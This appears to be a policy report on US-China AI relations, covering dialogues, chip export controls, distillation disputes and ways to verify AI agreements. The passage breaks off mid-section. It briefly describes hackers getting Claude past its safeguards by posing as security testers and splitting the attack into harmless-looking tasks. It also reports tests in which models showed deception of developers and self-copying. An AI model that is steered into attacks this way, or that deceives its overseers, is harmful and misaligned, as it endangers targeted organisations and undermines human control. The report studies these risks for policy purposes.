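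China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It defines these very narrowly, as weapons that kill, act without human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, strike indiscriminately and learn to exceed what their makers expected. Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China could accept the ban without giving up much. The United States has generally opposed a new treaty and preferred non-binding commitments. When the UN General Assembly called for further work on the subject in 2023, the United States voted in favour and China abstained.

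### Expert channels

Scientists from the two countries have agreed on more than their governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent researchers, including Bengio, the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The group first met in Britain in October 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, it proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

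In Venice six months later, the group asked governments to make emergency preparedness agreements, under which national authorities would coordinate if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. Two years later, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The similarity to the group's proposal is encouraging, but no official has credited the scientists, and other people had proposed similar channels.

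The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a research agenda, not a policy proposal. Around 100 participants, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sorted safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. They argued that competitors can share some of this work without losing an advantage, just as rival aircraft makers share safety information. Singapore belongs to the network of safety institutes and keeps close ties with China, so it can host contacts that would be awkward in Washington or Beijing.

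Britain's government has held a separate Track 1 (government-to-government) AI dialogue with China since 2025. Britain's testing institute works closely with the American one, so technical knowledge could in principle pass between the United States and China through this dialogue. It has no publicly known results so far, and British officials could not share American test materials without permission.

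In 2020 the Pentagon first heard through Track 2 that Chinese commanders feared an attack, which is the clearest traceable effect of unofficial contacts, though it comes from outside AI. In AI, these contacts have an effect mainly through people and ideas. Bengio takes part in IDAIS and leads the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel. At the UN Dialogue in Geneva, Tsinghua University and the Simon Institute, a Swiss policy organisation, held a joint event where the Tsinghua professor Xue Lan argued that scientific progress and the handling of global problems depend on open cooperation. Such meetings help officials find counterparts who understand the subject, but no commitment can yet be traced to any of them.

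### Which shared bodies can do more than talk?

The UN Security Council has the strongest powers because it can impose obligations on every country. It has held meetings on AI since July 2023. But the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it could act on an AI incident only if both allowed it. Even more governments can block decisions under the treaty on conventional weapons.

Standards bodies have less authority but a better record of finishing their work. The American and Chinese national standards organisations both vote in the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation should manage its AI systems, which outside auditors can use to certify companies. International trade rules encourage governments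 to base their technical regulations on such standards, so an agreed format for incident reports could become part of the law in both countries without a treaty.

That route is slow. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that consensus has become much harder to reach in a more fragmented world. Companies from both countries also try to get their own methods adopted. Standards work best for definitions, test methods and report formats, and they can't make a government disclose an accident.

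APEC could help in a smaller way. Its members include China, the United States and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and is outside the UN. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was due to host an APEC forum on AI in July 2026, which gave its staff a reason to meet foreign officials. APEC members decide by consensus and make no binding commitments, so APEC is better suited to joint exercises and exchanges of contacts than to rules.

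## Do the two governments fear the same risks enough to cooperate?

American and Chinese officials both fear that an AI system will escape human control, and that criminals or terrorists will use one to hack or to build weapons. These fears are probably enough for the two governments to warn each other about accidents. But they are too weak to support an agreement that would set either government back in the AI race, because each seems to worry more about falling behind the other.

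### How seriously does Beijing take the risk?

Karson and Koh report that Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and that he recently singled out "technological loss of control". They also report that Chinese specialists in AI risk were very concerned about Claude Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic released to a limited group in spring 2026. Leaders' speeches are not binding, so the documents that officials and companies work from are better evidence.

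China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee working with the Cyberspace Administration of China published in September 2024, lists the danger that a future AI system could acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control. The second edition, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and added the risk that AI spreads knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, however, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

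The rules that Chinese companies must meet before launching a public chatbot have a different emphasis. The same committee's February 2024 standard, which companies use for the required security assessment, lists 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, nine concern discrimination, and the other 14 cover business secrets, personal rights and reliability. The list does not include the risk that a model might evade its operators or help someone make a pathogen. For the assessment, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable.

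The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has most experience in checking models for content that the government censors, and sceptics conclude that Beijing means censorship when it talks about AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which makes the two easy to confuse. But the CAC can already hold back a model until the company has tested it, which no American agency can do, and it could add hacking tests to the assessment without a new law.

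Beijing's concern about AI is probably real, though it has not yet led to many binding rules. A second doubt is that Beijing may be exaggerating its fear to persuade the Americans to slow down, since a country that is behind gains when the leader pauses. But officials who only wanted to influence Washington would have little reason to put AI accidents in China's domestic emergency plan.

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. Its members include Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and several of the scientists involved have warned publicly about catastrophic risks. Beijing has given these scientists an official platform abroad but no authority over companies.

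### What Chinese laboratories test and publish

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has state backing, published the most detailed Chinese study of dangerous capabilities in July 2025. It tested leading models in seven areas:

- hacking
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- carrying out AI research without supervision
- deceiving developers
- copying themselves
- conspiring with other AI systems

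The laboratory set a yellow line for each area, beyond which a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line, beyond which it is too dangerous to use. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-copying. American laboratories test for most of the same risks, so specialists in the two countries could compare results without first agreeing on what counts as dangerous.

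These results are old for a fast-moving field, and a research institute's report doesn't show what companies do. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, promised to have teams try to make their models misbehave before release. A year later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai grades in the D range for safety practice. Two American companies, Meta and xAI, also got grades in that range.

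In July 2026, Kimi K3 attempted every kind of attack that British and American testers asked for, which suggests that promises have not always produced working safeguards. Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking skills is more encouraging, since the delay required the company to give something up and publishing a framework does not.

### How one model changed minds in Washington

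In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Trump had already revoked Biden's main order on AI. Karson and Koh think the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview then prompted a shift in the administration's view of AI risk. Anthropic restricted access because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Officials who had dismissed AI risk as speculation now faced a working American product that its developer thought too dangerous to sell freely. They could also expect a rival model, perhaps an open-weight one from China, to match it within months.

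Officials' behaviour changed quickly. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump said he and Xi had discussed "guardrails", and Bessent said the two countries would start talks, probably within four to eight weeks, on a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. In June Trump signed the order inviting companies to let security agencies test their models before release. The talks with Beijing started later than Bessent had predicted, with the first session on 20 September, 18 weeks after the summit.

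Trump himself has not gone much further. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", VOA reports. Mint cites a Fox News report from the same week in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. The simplest explanation for these remarks is that Trump will accept tests and warnings but resists anything that could slow American companies.

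Some of Trump's officials have distrusted the subject of AI safety altogether. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Other American politicians want much stricter limits on AI. The Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't be sure that a later administration will share Bessent's view of the risks.

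### Where the fears differ

| Risk | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Xi's warnings, and a principle in the national framework | Bessent wants human judgment kept in command, but Trump resists new limits |
| Hacking and weapons in private hands | In the framework, but not in the standard for launching chatbots | The main reason for the change in 2026 |
| Content that threatens political order | The centre of the binding rules | Not on the public agenda for the talks |
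| The other country's AI power | Fears a technological "blockade" | Fears losing its lead |

The two governments agree most about the risk of accidents. Both also fear terrorists with powerful models, but the obvious remedies would affect the two countries unequally. Keeping such models from terrorists would mean restricting the release of weights, which many leading Chinese companies publish and most leading American ones don't. Beijing could see a protocol like the one Bessent described in May as a request to give up a commercial strength in the name of safety.

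### Chips and the rule of 16 November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing that they strengthen China's armed forces. In 2023 it also banned exports to other countries when the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but the rule did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time on chips in a country such as Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that demand moved from China to data centres in neighbouring countries. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that writes export rules, had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside them.

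The new rule closes that route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". To calculate this figure, BIS multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

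989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar estimate of about 750 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need more than two years to do the computing that went into GPT-4. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to run a modest service, but not enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

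Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule's effect will depend heavily on enforcement. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites IFP's earlier forecast that China would rent nearly a third of its advanced compute abroad by the end of 2027 and get another 7% from smuggled chips.

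Beijing responded on 17 November to the new US rule restricting China's access to AI chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Both ministries said the rule broke understandings between the two presidents. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials were also unhappy with that bargain because they thought Chinese rare earth magnets were arriving too slowly.

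### Distillation

A company distils a rival's model by sending it large numbers of carefully chosen questions, recording the answers and training its own model to imitate them. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs.

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying of AI models and argued that copying can also strip out a model's guardrails (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They alleged that the companies had copied American models since at least 2024, sending requests by several routes to get around access restrictions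 (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). The agencies also said that the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

US intelligence agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how six Chinese AI companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. If so, Chinese laboratories would fall further behind once American companies blocked distillation. IFP estimates that distillation closes about half of the gap expected from compute, which suggests a smaller role. Distillation is also a less serious charge than stealing model weights, because a company that distils a model sees only its answers.

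After the US accused Chinese AI firms of copying AI technology, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China's progress came from self-reliance. She asked Washington to stop making false accusations and, in the same statement, called for more cooperation on AI (Rozen and Vicens, 2026, *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology*). A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the charges a deliberate attack on China's AI industry.

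This dispute affects safety work. The agencies advised American companies to alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese institute that tested an American model at length would collect the same kind of answers a distiller wants, so companies would have a commercial reason to refuse it access or limit its questions.

### The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair

On 29 October The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese businesswoman, Alice Huang, had gathered information for Beijing through a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials suspected of sending restricted chips to China. According to The Tribune's *Smear campaign against China* (2026), Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products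 despite its small local presence.

No one has independently confirmed the spying claims, and there is no public evidence that Jensen Huang knowingly took part in an intelligence operation, as Outlook India's *China Rejects Jensen Huang ‘Chinese Spy’ Allegations, Calls Claims A Smear* notes. Nvidia opened an investigation but said it had no reason to think anyone had compromised its secrets. An Nvidia spokesman had earlier said the company investigated the smuggling claims in 2025 and debunked them, according to Yeni Safak's *China slams 'groundless' report of spying on Nvidia's Jensen Huang*.

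Beijing called the report groundless from the start. On 12 November Mao Ning accused Washington of inventing spy stories "as a pretext for imposing a technological blockade", according to The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*. The chip rule followed four days later, just after Huang resigned, and that timing must have strengthened Beijing's suspicion. The affair weakened the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls at an important moment, though the sequence does not show that officials invented anything.

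The weakening was brief. Trump played down the spying claims in Shenzhen, and on 23 November he helped Huang get his job back, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that American chip policy depends partly on who has influence with the president that week.

### Espionage with the help of AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations worldwide. The hackers told the model that it was doing legitimate security testing and broke the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. A few of the break-in attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details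 that did not work. Outside specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for anyone to check the attribution.

Rozen and Vicens also cite a Reuters report of 31 July 2026 that Chinese military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of leading American models. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

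Beijing usually answers hacking charges by saying that it opposes all forms of hacking and that its accusers offer no proof. It also makes its own charges, as in October 2025, when China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of a long campaign against the centre that keeps China's official time. Both countries spy on each other's networks. An incident channel can't settle these complaints, and each new one makes it harder to believe a message claiming that a break-in was an accident.

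### Have the disputes stopped the talks?

| Dispute | Next high-level meeting | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| First distillation charge, 23 April | Beijing summit, 13 May | 20 days |
| Six companies named, 8 September | AI and trade talks in New York, 20 September | 12 days |
| Nvidia spying report, 29 October | Shenzhen summit, 19 November | 21 days |
| New chip rule, 16 November | Shenzhen summit, 19 November | 3 days |

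None of the disputes prevented the next meeting. Less than two weeks after the agencies named the six companies, Chinese state media described the New York talks as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)), and Bessent called them "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). The chip rule was due to take effect on 19 November (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)), the same day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen.

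This is a clear change from 2022 and 2023, when Beijing cancelled meetings and refused calls. One reason is that negotiators kept the disputes out of the talks. According to Huxiu's commentary, the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chip controls were not on the agenda in September, and the distillation charges were not discussed either. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese side did raise American restrictions, and no second round followed. The comparison suggests that keeping the subjects separate helps, though Biden also had only eight months left in office.

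A less comforting reason is that Beijing wanted something else from the meetings. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs Trump to stop a spiral of further controls. If she is right, the talks survived because of trade and chips rather than a shared fear of AI accidents, and they might end when one side no longer needs the trade truce.

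Beijing has so far held back its strongest reply. On 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but only until 27 January 2027. It is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and that the trade truce runs out on 10 January.

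The AI dialogue planned for 27 November was the most direct test so far, because officials would have met to discuss AI itself 11 days after the chip rule. It is unclear whether that session took place, so we know only that presidents and trade negotiators kept meeting. Bessent's role also makes it hard to keep safety talks separate from chip controls. He leads the AI dialogue for Washington, and BIS announced that his department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the chip rule. Vice Premier He would have to discuss shared dangers with an official whose department had just helped cut off part of China's computing power.

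### What each side fears the other will demand

If China demanded concessions for joining an incident channel, the obvious one would be more chips. Karson and Koh expect less of this bargaining if both governments see roughly equal risk.

If one government values a channel more than the other does, the other can ask for a concession in return. Suppose, using invented figures, that the channel is worth 10 points to Washington and 4 to Beijing. A concession that transfers 3 points of value from Washington to Beijing would leave each with a gain of 7, so Beijing can argue for one of that size. If the channel were worth 7 points to each, no concession would be needed.

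The same arithmetic limits what Beijing could get. If Washington would lose 100 points by easing the chip rule and only 10 by giving up the channel, it would give up the channel. A demand for chips would therefore end the channel without getting Beijing any chips. The more realistic danger is that each government hides how worried it is to avoid making concessions, and so convinces the other that it does not care.

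Huxiu's commentator in China worries about a different kind of concession. In September, American reports suggested that the channel would cover only incidents that threatened serious harm to national security. He asks who would decide which incidents qualify. If one side writes the definition, he argues, it could use the line to pressure the other at any time. He also points out that Beijing was slower than Washington to confirm the channel. When journalists first asked about it, the Foreign Ministry referred them to other departments. His concern about the definition is one writer's view, but it matches Beijing's complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security to justify chip controls.

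An agreed list of reportable events would reduce both fears. Beijing would know what it had agreed to report, and Washington would have less reason to suspect that every notice would come with a request.

### Which research can rivals share?

Sharing safety research can also strengthen a rival. Researchers began training models on people's judgments of their answers partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, but the method also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

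Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the problem in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four ways in which a joint project could backfire:

- it could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general
- it could help a rival catch up
- it could expose sensitive information
- it could give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software

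They then compared research on verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification methods and shared protocols looked most suitable for cooperation. Better ways to check what a data centre is doing do not make anyone's model more capable, and both sides have to understand a method before they can trust it. Protocols, such as the steps a laboratory follows when a model shows a dangerous skill, set out what people should do and need not reveal how the model works.

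Evaluations are harder to classify. Two governments can safely compare how many times to repeat a test or how to stop a model from seeing the answers in advance. Sharing the test questions themselves is riskier, for example when they test hacking skills. Shared infrastructure, such as a common way to identify AI agents online, could help trace a runaway agent, but a flaw in it would expose both countries at once.

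Some objections to cooperation remain whatever the topic. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so an American laboratory can't rely on a Chinese partner's promise of secrecy. Washington has also put Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its trade blacklist, which restricts the technology Americans may send them. Published research generally falls outside those restrictions. The easiest work to share is therefore whatever both sides are willing to publish, such as test methods, incident report forms and designs for verification tools.

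## Could each side check that the other keeps an AI agreement?

The United States and China could probably check a limit on the largest training runs, because such a run needs hundreds of thousands of chips and about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. They could not yet reliably check what each other's chips are computing. They have almost no way to check how people use a finished model or how an army makes decisions. The methods that work today depend heavily on inspectors, and neither country is likely to welcome a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

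### What needs checking

A voluntary notice needs no verification. If the United States tells China that an American AI agent has entered a Chinese network, Chinese technicians can look for the traces themselves, and China has given up nothing if the notice is wrong.

A limit is different, because a country that obeys it gives something up and wants to know that its rival has done the same. The evidence it needs depends on the limit:

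- For a ceiling on training compute, it needs to know how many chips the other country has and what they did.
- For a ban on releasing models before they pass agreed tests, it needs to know which models are running and whether they are the ones that passed.
- For a rule on military use, it needs to know whether a person or a machine made a decision, often in secret and in the middle of a fight.

### Why inspections can make a country less safe

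Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms agreements must meet two conflicting conditions. Each side must be able to see enough to catch the other cheating, but not so much that it gains a large military advantage. For example, inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, both sides keep arming even though a deal would leave them better off.

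In their mathematical model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches for it. Leaving aside the discount for future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most a cheat can lose when the deal ends. G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying.

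Suppose, with invented figures, that λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The right-hand side is then 4, and the left-hand side reaches 4 only if τ is at least one third. The watching state doesn't have to catch every attempt, but spies and satellites that caught one in ten would not be enough. Inspectors could raise τ, but they might also learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

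History fits this pattern fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit air forces. Factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its military stocks had run down. According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), the general difficulty with this kind of technology is that governments want to end a costly military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. AI chips have the same problem, since a data centre can switch from serving a chatbot to serving a weapons laboratory within hours.

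After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that guarded him. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had also hidden Iraq's weapons programmes. But the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. Washington took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that he was mainly protecting himself, and that the inspections could therefore never reassure the United States enough to prevent the 2003 war.

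The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can make inspections acceptable to both sides. The treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one production site, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. By then, Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

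### What AI inspectors could learn from nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the agency combines accounts of declared material with on-site inspections, remote surveillance, satellite images and environmental samples. IAEA staff also check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes.

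Inspectors could count chips and look for hidden rooms in a data centre much as they would at a nuclear site, but they would have no equivalent of nuclear samples. Nuclear work leaves material that a laboratory can identify, while *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace in a data centre separates permitted computing from prohibited computing. Inspectors would have to look at the computing itself, which contains the most valuable secrets: model weights, training methods and perhaps military work.

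Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way around this that later researchers have built on. (Chinchilla was a well-known language model of 2022.) His plan has three parts:

- Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory.
- The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and settings, so that inspectors can check whether it would really have produced those weights.
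- Governments track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a banned run had used 10% of a country's chips, a sample of 44 would have a 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%, chance of including at least one of them. A larger run could be detected with a smaller sample. This works only if the inspectors choose at random from all the chips and nobody has tampered with the saved copies.

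*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did a developer do the work it declared? Did that work follow the rules? Were the chips in known data centres used for anything else? Does the country have large stocks of undeclared chips? A sensible cheater would exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so a verification system that handled even one of them poorly would be a poor system overall.

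*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this work with seven other proposals. One of them, a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, recommends most of the same methods, including on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and proofs about training. It also recommends checking electricity use for signs of hidden data centres. The eight proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to be harder.

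### Finding a large data centre

This example assumes a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 48 times the estimated compute for GPT-4. The run lasts 90 days, and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the top speed of an Nvidia H100. Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the rest of the server and cooling.

10²⁷ ÷ (90 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 320,000 chips

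320,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 450 MW

A data centre that draws 450 megawatts (MW) needs power lines, substations and a very large cooling plant. Satellites can photograph all of this without the other country's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s at the slightly lower power use they assume. A row of cooling towers on a building of about 2,000 square metres suggests a data centre, because only 3% of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have cooling towers.

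Smaller data centres are harder to identify. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. One researcher's image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. This was a single small test, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

How useful satellites are therefore depends on where governments set the limit. Four of the eight proposals specify a limit for training, and those limits differ by a factor of 1,000.

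| Ceiling on a training run | Proposals that use it | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Above 10 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 | 320,000 | 450 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | No |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 320 | 0.45 MW | No |

A site with 10,000 chips, right at the edge of what satellites reliably reveal, could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months.

Electricity records are a second clue, if the power company shares them. Data centres draw a steady load day and night, unlike most offices. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and some of these use up to 500 MW in the United States, so even a 450 MW load doesn't prove that a site is a data centre.

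A government could also hide a data centre underground, underwater or inside a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be hard to conceal 100,000 H100s but can't rule it out. Hiding a data centre also involves more people who could talk. Baker and colleagues note that few companies know how to build data centres underwater.

### Keeping track of chips

A chip register would list each AI chip, its owner and its location from manufacture to destruction. It could reveal that chips were missing even if nobody knew where they were. The register is feasible because so few companies make the key parts: TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

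The chips already sold are the main gap. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. After further tracing, roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for three runs of the size in the example. An agreement would have to start with both countries declaring the chips they own, and each would have reason to doubt the other's list.

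Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rated checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to stop chips from reaching China illegally.

| Check | How it works | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Trace a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Relatively established | Low |
| Video inspection | View the data centre through cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
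| On-site inspection | Visit and compare serial numbers | Established | High |
| Return request | Ask the owner to send back chips at short notice | New | High |
| Location by delay | Time a chip's replies to servers in known places | New | High |

Location by delay uses a chip's response time to limit how far it can be from a server, because a signal covers at most 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The method requires no site visit, but it doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Each chip also has to prove its identity, usually with a secret key stored inside it. A smuggler who extracted the key could have another machine answer in the chip's place.

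These ratings assume an American seller is checking its own exports. A treaty would be harder to verify because China makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign inspectors would have to count production in Chinese factories. Beijing would want the same access to chips in the United States, where it has no export licences to use as leverage.

### Sending inspectors

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the chips, compare serial numbers and look for unexplained rooms or cables. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as possible now. Inspections take a lot of labour, however, and show only what was there that day. The survey also cites an earlier assessment that the strictest form of audit, which would add destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

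Inspectors can also be deceived during visits. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the charges, the men had already shipped the real servers, so they set up dummies with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm people's identities, examine the stickers and check that the machines run. A government could stage a far more convincing deception than the one these men allegedly planned.

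Inspectors are most useful when the rule is simple. They can confirm that a chip has no power much more easily than they can work out what a running chip is doing. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown, with regular checks that the machines stay off, as the reliable last resort. A pause in training would be the most expensive limit for companies but among the easiest to check in the data centres inspectors know about.

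Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that do not exist yet. They are right, but this brings back Coe and Vaynman's dilemma, because the kind of access that makes up for poor technology also exposes the most secrets.

### Devices that record or limit what chips do

Features inside the chip offer the most detailed view of how it is used. A chip could keep a signed record of each job, or refuse to run one without a licence. Chipmakers including Nvidia and Huawei already offer or have announced some of the necessary security features, but these have a poor record against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component in 2020 despite its high certification. Designers usually can't fix a hardware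 flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can add them to existing machines and both governments can take sample devices apart. The simplest is a power meter, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports encouraging results. In most large training runs, the chips calculate together, exchange results and repeat, so their power use rises and falls regularly. The researchers looked for that pattern in data centres whose operators claimed to be running only finished models.

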